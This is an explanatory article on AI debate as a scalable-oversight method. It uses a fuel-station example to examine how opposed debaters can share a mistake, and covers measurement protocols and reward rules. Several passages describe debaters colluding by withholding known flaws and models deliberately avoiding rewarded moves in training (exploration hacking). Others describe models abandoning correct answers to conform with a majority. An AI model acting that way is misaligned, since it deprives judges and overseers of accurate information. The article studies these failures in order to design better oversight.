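# Keeping AI debaters from settling on the same mistake

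## How opposed debaters can share a mistake

In AI debate, two or more AI systems argue over a question and a judge, human or AI, decides who argued better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for cases where the system knows more than its supervisor. A person who cannot check an expert's answer may still be able to follow an argument between two experts who each have a reason to find the other's mistakes. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to a system whose work the supervisor cannot fully evaluate.

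Debate depends on the debaters to expose each other's errors to the judge. A shared error, meaning a false belief or faulty step on which all the debaters rely, has no one to expose it, so it can survive even when both sides argue honestly and hard.

### The debate game

The simplest version has two debaters, Alice and Bob, and runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
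3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each debater's reward depends on winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

Step 5 makes the game zero-sum, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) writes as $u_2 = -u_1$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two debaters' payoffs. In training, a model plays both sides against itself with the verdict as the reward, and training strengthens the moves that won. After training, the developer can stop after step 2 and take the model's answer without any debate. A mistake that no opponent punished in training then appears in an answer that no opponent checks.

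Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob responds that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement contests one point, so the debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and the judge never sees the rest. That path is informative only if we assume that a strong opponent would have steered towards any weak point.

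Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honest play should win. They hope that in every Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings but not others. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the same proposal, adds that training is not guaranteed to produce optimal play or correct statements.

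The claim compares how hard it is to lie with how hard it is to refute a lie, and a debater has to do the refuting. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes the original rule as having the judge automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie, so a lie that nobody catches goes unpunished. The claim therefore does not cover a flaw that neither debater raises, whether because both believe the falsehood or because the one who recognizes it prefers to keep quiet.

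The same gap is visible in the mathematics. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a simple algorithm $H$ that outputs 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". A debate of two statements, $x$ from Alice and $y$ from Bob, then decides whether

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, whether Alice can say something about the question $q$ that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. With more alternating statements the formula grows, and in the limit debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. All of this depends on "whatever Bob replies", which ranges over every possible reply. An actual Bob chooses from a smaller set $Y_B$, the replies that he can think of and is willing to make, so an actual debate only establishes that

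$$\exists x\,\forall y \in Y_B\; H(q,x,y)=1.$$

If the decisive objection lies outside $Y_B$, a false answer from Alice goes unrefuted. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy. It assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would have no such limits on what they can find.

Their one experiment doesn't test whether opposed debaters can share a mistake either. The debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters declared their digits in advance and took turns revealing pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. But the researchers had assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie, so one debater always defended the right digit.

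### An error that nobody raises

Suppose the crew of a remote station asks how many days its fuel will last. The tank holds 2,000 litres. Both debaters accept that the station burns 50 litres a day, but it actually burns 80.

Alice divides 2,000 litres by 50 litres a day and says 40 days. Bob objects that nobody should plan to run the tank dry. He sets aside a 10% reserve, divides the remaining 1,800 litres by 50, and says 36 days. They argue only about the reserve. Bob has the stronger argument, and the judge rules for him. With his reserve and the true consumption of 80 litres a day, the right answer is 22.5 days, so the verdict is 13.5 days too high.

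Every rule of the game held. Bob contested Alice's answer, made a sound point and won with it. The debate even improved matters, since Alice's figure was too high by 17.5 days and Bob's by only 13.5. But the daily consumption was a shared assumption, a premise that all the debaters accept and therefore never argue about. A judge who reasons that two determined opponents would surely have attacked a bad number will trust the consumption figure more after the debate than before it. (The judge may of course hold beliefs about consumption already, which can help or make things worse.)

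Suppose Bob discovers the true figure halfway through. If he reports it, he shows that both Alice's 40 days and his own 36 are wrong. Irving and colleagues want a debater who switches arguments to lose, because a well-trained debater would have opened with its best answer. But they also instruct the judge to favour whoever said the most useful true thing, which would count in Bob's favour, and it is far from clear which instruction a judge would follow here. In a variant they sketch, a new pair of agents takes over at each step, so Bob would at least not have to defend what an earlier agent said.

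They did see parts of this problem. They worry that a debater could slip in a statement with a hidden flaw and the opponent could fail to point it out. They also note that Bob's case may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the human judge does not. In that case the judge at least has a doubt to start from, but in the fuel station example nobody does.

### Two procedures with one name

Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from a different procedure that is also called debate. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of one language model answer a question separately. Each copy then read the others' answers and updated its own, and the cycle repeated. There was no judge and no reward for winning. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems was 81.8%, compared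 with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a plain majority vote.

Here, multi-agent debate means that several models answer, read each other's answers, revise, and usually vote. Oversight debate means the kind proposed in 2018, in which debaters compete to convince a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge's verdict is the output or the training reward. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) make the same distinction in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) distinguishes the two by purpose, with oversight debate providing a training signal from a weak judge and multi-agent debate improving a finished model's answers.

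Real designs can mix competition with cooperation. *Enhancing LLM Performance Through Debate* (Chun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied multi-agent debate to programming tasks, with three debaters and an AI judge that picks the acceptable response. In Elasky and colleagues' version of oversight debate, a proposer gives an answer and a critic either agrees or disagrees, so both can win or both can lose. Designers should therefore look at what a set-up rewards, whatever it is called.

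Findings about multi-agent debate do not automatically apply to zero-sum debate, or the reverse. Agents in multi-agent debate converge partly because their instructions invite them to revise their answers after reading the others'. A debater whose reward depends on beating its opponent has much less reason to adopt the opponent's answer. Conversely, an argument about what is rewarded in a zero-sum game hardly applies to models that nobody trained on the outcome of their debates. Evidence about the false beliefs that models hold before debating should carry over best, since both procedures start from the same models.

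The evidence on oversight debate itself is mixed. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, found some evidence that debate improves judges' accuracy when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, but no such gain so far when that advantage is small or absent. Elasky and colleagues then tested the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. In three of five pairings of models, judges who heard a critic as well as the proposer scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher at telling right answers from wrong ones than judges who heard the proposer alone. Adding a critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the answer for itself far less often once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that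 five pairings is a small number. Still, the result is evidence against treating a critic as a safeguard in itself, since one that misses the wrong consumption figure leaves the judge no better informed and possibly less careful.

### Three causes

Collusion, shared blind spots and conformity can all leave the same wrong number standing in the fuel debate, but they call for different treatment.

Debaters collude when they leave each other's flaws unmentioned although they could point them out, even if they never agreed to do so. For example, Bob has read the station's fuel log and knows about the 80 litres, but keeps it to himself because he expects to do better that way. A strictly zero-sum reward discourages this, since any gain for one side is a loss for the other, but small changes to the rules can make collusion worthwhile again. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* describes a flaw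 so intricate that raising it may confuse the judge. If a confused judge counts as a loss for both debaters, silence can be the better move. Rewarding both debaters for joint honesty has a similar problem, because they could agree on lies that sound consistent.

Even a well-built zero-sum game is open to exploration hacking, in which a model in training avoids a well-rewarded move so that training does not reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues mention debaters that withhold good counterarguments because they do not want humans to know about them. Larger rewards do not prevent this, because the model gives up reward on purpose, and Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. Debaters that collude already have the knowledge they withhold, so rewards for revealing it, backed by checks that they are not holding back in training, could counter the collusion.

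A shared blind spot is a flaw that no debater can see, usually because the debaters had similar training. Alice and Bob both learned the 50 litres from the same outdated manual. The standard recipe for oversight debate makes shared blind spots likely. Irving and colleagues recommend giving both debaters the same weights, the numbers that training sets inside a model, so that neither is strong enough to tell lies the other cannot refute. This is a good reason, but debaters with the same weights also have the same false beliefs. *ReConcile* (2023) shows this in a multi-agent debate between copies of ChatGPT, where every copy kept the same wrong answer throughout.

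Models from different developers are less alike than copies of one model, but they may still be more alike than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial agreement between models on questions that both get wrong, and more of it between more accurate models, so improving the models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But at least one of the fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so they rarely all failed on the same one. The extreme case is what Buhl and colleagues call an obfuscated argument, whose flaw would take either debater an unmanageable amount of computation to find. A larger reward for finding a flaw doesn't help when neither debater is able to find it, but knowledge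 or methods from outside the pair could, such as a debater with different training or a check of the premises against records.

A debater conforms when it adopts an answer because others hold it, not because of a reason they gave. Bob starts with 80 litres, reads that Alice uses 50, and changes his number to match. Du and colleagues found their models rather "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback had made them so. Prompts that told the models to trust their own solutions more led to longer debates and better final answers. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that models often switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after reading their peers' reasoning, and that accuracy could fall during a debate even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Rules on when and for what reasons a debater may change its answer could address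 this kind of mistake, because the debater had the correct answer before it conformed.

In practice, these causes combine. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) uses an analysis by Estornell and Liu that splits each agent's output into its own prior belief and a skew from its peers' answers. Two agents with the same false prior form a majority, and the skew then pulls a third agent away from the right answer. But Du and colleagues saw some debates end on the correct answer even though every copy began with an incorrect one, which is plausible when the copies make mistakes in different places and can see each other's mistakes.

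For *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) read 100 failed multi-agent debates and assigned each a cause. In 65, the agents had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, the right answer came up but the final selection step missed it. The other 18 either degenerated into repetition or format errors, or had a correct agent give way to a wrong consensus. These proportions are rough, since most of the models were small and sorting transcripts by hand takes judgement. Wynn and colleagues' groups, which mixed strong and weak models, may well have contained a correct agent more often and so had more correct answers to lose to conformity. But if Li and colleagues' proportions are anywhere near typical, protecting a lone dissenter would not prevent most failures, because most of the failed debates had no dissenter.

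## Telling a shared error from well-founded agreement

When Alice and Bob both say that the fuel will last 40 days, they may be right, or they may have learned the same wrong consumption figure. The two cases look the same to the judge. A designer can tell them apart only on questions with known answers, and even then can measure only how often these debaters, under these rules, agree on something false.

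### Counting errors before and after the exchange

The test needs a set of questions with known answers, as close as possible to the questions that the debate will have to settle.

1. Have each debater answer every question alone, and record its answer and its reasons.
2. Run the debate under the intended rules.
3. Count the joint errors, meaning the questions on which all debaters are wrong, before and after the exchange.
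4. Among the joint errors, count the identical wrong answers.
5. For each round, count the answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.
6. Repeat the run with the same number of turns, but without showing the debaters each other's messages.

The answers from step 1 are the only ones the other debater cannot have influenced, and nobody can reconstruct them from the transcript.

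Step 5 counts changed answers round by round because a debate can improve answers at first and then make them worse. In *MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025), two copies of GPT-4o named attributes of products, such as the shape of a pendant, from a picture and a title. The first exchange corrected more answers than it spoiled, but by the next round the spoiled answers had begun to outnumber the corrected ones. If the rules forbid debaters to change their answers, the designer can count changes in the judge's answer instead.

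Step 6 separates the effect of the other debater from the effect of thinking twice. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) used this control with groups of three copies of the same model. Debating copies gave unanimous wrong answers more often than copies that reconsidered alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model. Yet debate was more accurate than a majority vote on the first answers, by about one point in two of the three models. Someone who measured only accuracy would have seen a small improvement and missed the rise in unanimous errors.

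The procedure needs known answers, which people can supply only for questions they can check, while oversight debate is meant for questions they can't. The measured rate may understate the rate on those harder questions, and there is no obvious way to find out by how much.

### An example with 200 questions

Suppose Alice and Bob each answer 200 questions alone, and each gets 60 wrong, or 30%. If their errors were independent, the expected number of joint errors would be

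$$200 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 18.$$

The designer finds 40 cases where Alice and Bob are both wrong, 22 more than expected if their errors were independent. Luck is a poor explanation for the excess, since with 60 errors each, chance would typically move the count by only about three. When Alice is wrong, Bob is also wrong two times in three.

So the errors have something in common, but it need not be a false belief, because differences in difficulty alone can produce the whole excess of joint errors. Suppose 110 of the questions are easy ones that neither debater misses. The other 90 are hard, and each debater misses two-thirds of them, independently of the other. Each then gets 60 questions wrong, and the number of joint errors is $90 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 40$.

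Identical wrong answers help narrow down why two debaters are both wrong. Suppose both miss the same 40 questions, each with ten options. If they picked at random among the nine wrong options, they would choose the same one on only four or five questions. If they match on 30, they probably learned the same falsehoods, or the questions mislead both in the same way. The answer key could also be wrong, which is worth checking by hand first. Conformity can't be the cause, because neither debater had seen the other's answers.

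But this count misses some shared errors. In the fuel debate, Alice and Bob gave different answers that relied on the same wrong figure. Step 1 therefore records reasons as well as answers.

All 40 questions are dangerous, not just the 22, because on each of them the debate starts with nobody holding the right answer. Replacing Bob with an equally accurate debater whose errors were unrelated to Alice's would still leave about 18 such questions.

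Suppose the two debaters then debate and keep every answer that both had right. On the 40 questions that only one had right, they settle on the right answer 25 times and a wrong one 15 times. On the 40 questions that both had wrong, they find the right answer 5 times.

| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 120 | 150 |
| One right | 40 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 50 |

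The debate raised each debater's accuracy from 70% to 75%, with 35 changes from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong. But there are now 50 joint errors instead of 40, and the judge can no longer detect any of them from a disagreement between the debaters. The counts don't show whether the 15 bad changes came from conformity or from a persuasive bad argument.

### Planting an error

On ordinary questions, a designer often doesn't know which premises the debaters share, so can't count how often they expose a false one. One way around this is to deliberately give the debaters the same false premise.

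1. Choose questions that every debater answers correctly when alone.
2. Write a false premise that leads to a wrong answer, and give it to all the debaters. For the remote station, this could be a note that it burns 50 litres a day. Leave some evidence against the premise within reach, such as a fuel log.
3. Run the debates. Count how often a debater tells the judge that the premise is false or doubtful, and how often the debate ends on the wrong answer.
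4. Run the debates again with a true premise in the same place, to catch debaters that simply attack everything. Then run them with the false premise given to one debater only, to see whether exposing it takes an opponent who never received it.
5. Afterwards, ask each debater in private whether the premise is true.

Step 5 helps to separate the causes. A debater that rejects the premise in private but didn't challenge it in the debate may have been colluding, conforming or just trusting its instructions. One that still accepts the premise in private probably has a blind spot, at least for that premise.

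*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), the closest published experiment, measured final accuracy but did not count exposures. It gave the same false passage to none, one, two or all of three debaters, and compared each debate with a majority vote among three separate answers, with the same number of answerers reading the passage. When one debater had read it, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and it was worse on moral questions. When two or all three had read it, debate beat the vote by up to 24 percentage points. Two of the three models showed this gain on every task. The third showed it only on some tasks, and its debates did worse than the vote on commonsense questions.

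Debaters who have all read the same falsehood can sometimes correct the error through debate. This may be because the passage didn't always persuade its readers. In debates with a single misled agent, that agent opened with the intended wrong answer only 30% to 64% of the time, so a group that has read the same passage may still include someone who doesn't believe it. Debate doesn't always correct a shared error, though. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), where all the debaters read evidence containing the same misleading sentence, debate turned correct group decisions wrong far more often than it corrected wrong ones.

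Models also accept premises despite having the knowledge to reject them. Becker and colleagues describe a digital forensics test in which Trivedi showed models an examiner's interpretation of file timestamps. The interpretation relied on the unsupported premise that Windows 10 disables last-access updates by default. Most of the models confirmed the interpretation without objecting, although they had the relevant knowledge.

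A planted premise is still an imperfect stand-in for a false belief acquired in training. When Becker and colleagues added one sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable, accuracy under voting recovered by up to 18 points. The models evidently still had the right knowledge and had deferred to the passage. Alice and Bob, who both learned 50 litres from an outdated manual, don't know a better figure. A high exposure rate in this test therefore probably overestimates the rate for real blind spots. A low rate is a bad sign for both planted premises and real blind spots.

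### How one round removed the disagreement

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, tracked how disagreement among models changes when they debate. Seven models from seven providers judged whether 600 pieces of code were correct, and the true answers came from running the code against full test suites. The models first judged alone, then went through three rounds of multi-agent debate. In each round, every model saw the other six models' verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and judged again.

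Shu followed the 291 pieces of code for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round. The seven models were unanimous on 39.5% of them before the debate, 95.2% after one round, and 99.3% after three. The accuracy of the majority verdict rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%.

To find out what caused the agreement, Shu reran the first round of debate with some of the information removed or replaced. The results below are for the 280 pieces of code that all versions had in common.

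| What each model received before judging again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first, separate verdicts) | 43% |
| A request to look again, with no verdicts from others | 84% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 90% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 94% |

A second look alone accounted for about 80% of the rise in unanimity. Showing the real verdicts accounted for about 12%, and showing the reasons for about 8%. The arguments contributed 4.3 percentage points of unanimity (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1).

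This split may understate the effect of arguments, because the models saw only short excerpts of each other's reasoning. The version with reasons also had a longer prompt, which could itself have affected the results. Still, most of the agreement formed without any contact between the models, so conformity cannot explain that part. Perhaps the models revise their answers in similar ways when they reconsider, which would be another similarity between models from different developers, but Shu's experiment doesn't establish the cause.

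Others' verdicts had more effect on the direction of the changes. In the real debate, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority that the model had seen. When the majority was random, 89.5% still did. One model correctly caught a bug, then dropped its objection, saying that most reviewers considered the code correct. A model that gives in may not be convinced. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examined the internals of models that had yielded to a unanimous wrong majority on factual questions. Some still represented the fact supporting their original answer while stating the majority's.

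The majority was wrong on 24 pieces of code before the debate and on 22 after it. Only 8 of the first 24 errors were unanimous, but all of the last 22 were. Shu concludes, correctly, that debate erased the dissent that had flagged two-thirds of the errors. But dissent was a weaker warning than this suggests, because about 60% of all verdicts were split before the debate, including most of the correct ones. At that point, split verdicts were wrong 9% of the time and unanimous ones 7%. Narrow splits were a better warning. Over all 600 pieces of code, the majority was right in 65.3% of the 4–3 votes and 85.5% of the rest.

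The loss matters to anyone who wants to add an outside check. Shu replaced one model's vote with the result of running the code on a fifth of its tests. Before the debate, this changed the majority verdict in only 8 of 2,037 substitutions, all 8 involving the same two pieces of code, and corrected an error each time. After one round of debate, it changed no verdicts, because one vote can't overturn a near-unanimous panel.

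The 291 pieces of code are easier than the original 600. Most of the others were dropped because one model's replies were unreadable, and the dropped pieces were disproportionately disputed cases. With that model excluded, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. A smaller run on mathematics problems had similar results: unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2%, and unanimous errors rose from one to seven.

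### Stopping when everyone agrees

Many designs end a debate as soon as the debaters agree and output the agreed answer. This saves computation, but it treats agreement as proof. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), which proposes a statistical stopping rule of this kind, lists two ways the rule can fail. The debaters may agree on a wrong answer at once, or they may start divided and drift towards one, and a rule that checks only for agreement accepts the wrong answer in either case.

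In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often debating models agree on a wrong answer. Three models from different developers debated 4,158 multiple-choice questions in eight subjects, from law to mathematics, over four rounds. When the models agreed before the last round, their answer was wrong 5.1% of the time in mathematics and 32.1% of the time in law. By the last round, they were unanimous on a wrong answer to 586 questions (14.1%). This happened on 23.9% of the 1,963 questions on which they had disagreed at first.

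Their remedy is a filter that decides when to pass a question to a human. Each model gives a probability for each of the ten options, and the filter averages them. Call the average for option $y$ $\bar P(y)$. The filter then needs a cut-off, which it takes from $n$ calibration questions with known answers:

1. For each calibration question, compute the score $1-\bar P(\text{right answer})$. It is high when the models gave the right answer little credence.
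2. Sort the scores from low to high, and let $\hat q$ be the score at position $\lceil 0.95\,(n+1)\rceil$.
3. On a new question, keep every option with $\bar P(y) \ge 1-\hat q$.
4. If exactly one option remains, act on it. If several remain, pass them to a human as a shortlist. If none remains, ask for a full review.

This technique is called conformal prediction. If the new questions resemble the calibration questions, the options kept will include the right answer at least 95% of the time on average. The guarantee applies to a round fixed in advance, not to a debate that stops as soon as one option remains, and it doesn't hold for each individual question.

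On law questions, for example, $\hat q$ was 0.997 in the last round, so the filter kept every option to which the models gave an average probability of at least 0.3%. The cut-off had to be that low because the models had given the right answer even less than 0.3% on about one calibration question in twenty. The filter therefore kept almost seven of the ten options on a typical law question, and a human had to decide nearly all the law questions.

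Across all eight subjects, the filter flagged 480 of the 586 unanimous wrong answers in the last round (81.9%). It also flagged about 1,100 of the 3,434 unanimous right answers (31.9%), so a human would review more than two right answers for each wrong one caught. About 4% of the unanimous answers the filter let through were wrong, compared with 14.6% of all unanimous answers. This is a real improvement if a human reviewer is affordable.

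But the filter detects doubt, and models can share an error without any doubt. In mathematics, the models were usually right and highly confident, and the filter caught only 4 of the 35 unanimous wrong answers. A designer most needs to catch these confident errors. Conformal prediction also isn't essential to the result. Aуsimple rule that passes a question to a human whenever the leading option averages below 95% flagged 79.4% of the wrong agreements and only 26.8% of the right ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such rules do about as well. Conformal prediction adds the average guarantee and the shortlist.

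### What agreement after a discussion is worth

Agreement is evidence for an answer to the extent that debaters agree more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong. After three rounds in Shu's experiment, all 22 wrong verdicts and 267 of the 269 right ones were unanimous, so unanimity no longer helped distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, unanimous answers were more reliable when the three models had agreed from the start. They did so on 2,195 questions, about 5% of which ended in a unanimous wrong answer. When the models first disagreed and then became unanimous, their answer was wrong about a quarter of the time. Part of this gap arises because disputed questions are harder. But a judge who sees only the final consensus doesn't know whether the models initially disagreed, and so can't tell a 5% risk of error from a 25% one. Initial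 unanimity was much less informative among Shu's judges, possibly because they had only two verdicts to choose from, which made it easy to agree on a wrong one.

The first answers therefore deserve more weight than the final agreement. Batra and colleagues found that as debates went on, three copies of a model came to be worth roughly one independent vote, while copies that reconsidered without talking kept substantially more of their independence. A debate can still produce a better answer, as it did in most of Wang and colleagues' subjects. The judge should count that answer as one opinion, with an error rate measured on questions with known answers, and should run any outside check on the separate answers before the debate starts.

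None of these experiments rewarded a debater for defeating another. If Bob is rewarded for proving Alice wrong and still finds nothing to object to, his agreement should be stronger evidence that she is right than the agreement of a model asked to reconsider, though how much stronger depends on what Bob knows.

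## Setting rewards so that exposing a flaw pays

Suppose Bob has read the fuel log and knows that the station burns 80 litres a day. Whether he tells the judge depends on what he expects to gain, which the designer controls through the reward. Rewards mainly help prevent collusion, though they can also help with flaws that a debater suspects but can't locate.

### Why debate starts from zero-sum rewards

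Collusion is attractive only if both debaters do better by sparing each other than by attacking, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* relies on the standard theorem that a player's expected payoff is the same in every Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. The debaters therefore can't both prefer an equilibrium in which they spare each other to one in which they attack.

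Debaters in a zero-sum game have no reason to trade favours, even if they remember past debates. Repeated play usually makes cooperation easier, since Bob might let a flaw pass today if Alice will let one pass tomorrow. But Irving and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game, a debater does at least as well by treating every debate as separate.

In the formal version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one debater's expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts the claim, and the other's is one minus that probability. If the protocol works, the debater defending the right answer always has a higher expected payoff than its opponent, even with limited computing time. This result is the justification for training by self-play, but it concerns debaters who play well. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that the 2018 proposal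 mentions the zero-sum feature only briefly and never analyses the resulting game.

Rewarding both debaters for joint honesty would bring back collusion, because a judge can only reward what looks honest. In the fuel debate, Alice and Bob would both earn the reward by repeating the 50-litre figure, and neither would have a reason to dispute it.

Smaller departures from zero-sum rewards can do similar damage. Vojtěch Kovařík's *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* gives an example in which pointing out a hard-to-explain flaw would raise a debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The paper gives no starting odds, so suppose that the debater would otherwise win half the time, and that pointing out the flaw raises this to 55% when the judge isn't confused. Overall, the debater would then win 49.5% of the time, lose 40.5%, and confuse the judge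 in the remaining 10%. If a confused judge declares a draw, the debater should point out the flaw, since it would win more often than it loses. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, it would lose 50.5% of the time and should keep quiet. A penalty for inconclusive debates, which might seem to encourage clarity, can therefore give a debater a reason to hide a fatal flaw.

Even with zero-sum rewards, both debaters can end up wanting the same outcome. One commenter on Kovařík's post imagines two debaters, one rewarded when a person presses a button and the other when the person doesn't. In training, every press sends current through a wire, so the first debater might learn to want a finger on the button and the second to want no current in the wire. Both could then get what they want by persuading the person to cut the wire and then press the button. Different beliefs can have the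 same effect. In Kovařík's example, one person believes that something is chocolate and an enemy believes that it is poison, so both are happy for the first person to eat it.

Kovařík replies that he had assumed identical copies, which would rule out most of these cases. But identical copies also share blind spots. A designer who replaces Bob with a different model, which might know the right consumption figure, loses some of this protection against collusion, though it is unclear how much.

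### What Bob gains by telling the judge

The fuel debate is again the example, with Alice's answer fixed at 40 days and Bob's at 36. The debater whose answer the judge thinks is closer to the truth wins and gets +1, and the loser gets −1. The probabilities in this example are invented.

If nobody mentions the true consumption, Bob wins 90% of such debates because he has the better argument about the reserve, so his expected reward is 0.8. If someone reveals it, the judge learns that the right answer is 22.5 days. Bob's answer is still closer, and he wins 95% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.9. Revealing the figure raises Bob's expected reward by 0.1 and lowers Alice's by the same amount, so Alice stays silent.

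Bob has only a weak reason to speak. Suppose the news has a 10% chance of confusing the judge so badly that the verdict becomes a coin toss. Bob's chance of winning is then 90.5%, and his gain shrinks to 0.01. If he has only one statement left and another use for it, he will probably keep quiet about the news.

This is a general weakness of zero-sum rewards. They depend on how the debaters compare, and a shared error damages both answers, so most of its effect on the reward cancels out. If Alice and Bob had both said 40 days, neither would have gained anything by exposing the error. Changing the reward can reduce this problem or make it worse.

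| Reward rule | Bob's gain from exposing the figure | Alice's gain from exposing it |
|---|---|---|
| The nearer answer wins | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| The nearer answer wins, but both said 40 days | 0 | 0 |
| Both lose if the judge finds both answers wrong | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| The nearer answer wins, and whoever exposes a false premise takes 0.5 from the other | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| The nearer answer wins, and both receive 0.5 when a false premise comes out | +0.6 | +0.4 |

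If both debaters lose when both are wrong, they share an interest in hiding the error. The transfer of 0.5 instead gives them a reason to expose it, and keeps the game zero-sum. Any transfer above 0.1 gives Alice a reason to speak before Bob does, and a transfer still works when both answers are the same.

A bonus for both debaters produces the same gains in this debate, but it also lets them increase their combined reward by planting a false premise and then exposing it. With a transfer from one debater to the other, staging an exposure doesn't change their combined reward.

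The transfer has its own cost, because it also tempts debaters to attack true premises. Suppose that a debater whose challenge fails must pay the other an amount $c$, and that the judge wrongly upholds a bad challenge with probability $e$. A bad challenge is then worth making when

$$0.5\,e > c\,(1-e).$$

With $c=0.5$, it pays only if the judge is wrong more than half the time. With $c=0.1$, it pays once the judge is wrong more than one time in six. The rule therefore suits premises that the judge can check, as with a consumption figure and a fuel log. (Letting Bob replace his 36 days with 22.5 would also change his incentives, but that concerns the rules on positions, which the next section covers.)

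*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) argues for dropping the competition altogether. It reports that dishonest debaters in competitive transcripts invented evidence and used an overconfident tone, and that debaters repeated each other's arguments instead of checking them. Its alternative gives each debater the utility

$$I(Y;\,m_i \mid X_0, M^{(t-1)}),$$

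which is the information that debater $i$'s message $m_i$ adds about the right answer $Y$, given the context $X_0$ and all earlier messages $M^{(t-1)}$. Under this rule, the 80 litres would be the most valuable thing that either debater could say, whatever answers they had given.

The formula uses the right answer, which nobody knows in oversight debate. The judge would therefore have to estimate how informative each message was, and two debaters could again be rewarded for telling a consistent false story. In the protocol built on this idea, debaters are asked to fill in missing points and look for weaknesses in their own claims, and their quotations are checked for an exact match with the source. The quotation check would be just as useful in a competitive debate.

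### Scoring each statement

Abram Demski defends a different departure from zero-sum rewards in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. His game runs as follows.

1. One debater opens with a proposal.
2. The debaters take turns replying. The debate stops at random, or when neither has more to say.
3. After each reply, the judge assesses it on the assumption that nobody will refute it.
4. If the reply seems to defeat the previous statement, its author gains 1 point and the other debater loses 2. A concession or an unconvincing reply scores 0.

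Points accumulate, so a debater who has already told one lie still loses points by telling another. Demski wants a beaten debater to concede. A winner-takes-all rule would instead encourage it to try anything that might still win.

Suppose a debater can make a false reply that the judge will accept at first. It earns 1 point immediately. Let $p$ be the chance that the debate then stops, $r$ the chance that the opponent refutes the lie if the debate goes on, and $L$ the loss for being refuted. The lie is worth

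$$1-(1-p)\,r\,L.$$

With $L=1$, the lie gains points on average whenever it has any chance of escaping refutation, so a debater should always try for the last word. With $L=2$, the lie loses points on average if $(1-p)\,r$ is more than one half. Demski therefore makes the loss larger than the gain.

But the same arithmetic applies to an honest objection. Suppose Bob reveals the 80 litres, and Alice has a 70% chance of finding a false reply that convinces the judge. If the debate stops with probability 0.1, Bob's objection is worth $1-0.9\times0.7\times2=-0.26$ points. He does better by conceding, and the wrong figure goes uncorrected. Under a simple win-or-lose rule, conceding would certainly lose him the debate, so he would object.

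Rohin Shah raised this problem in the comments on the post, and Demski agreed it was a bad one. Shah also argued that if every statement, true or false, has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game separates honest statements from dishonest ones. Demski still hopes that false rebuttals are harder to find during training, even if they always exist. He added a note conceding that the post gives little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scores.

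The objection does not affect one advantage of Demski's proposal. Neither debater ever needs to lie in his game, so a developer who could detect lying from a model's internals could penalize every lie. In a zero-sum debate, that penalty would disrupt the game, because the second debater may have to defend a falsehood when the first has already given the best answer.

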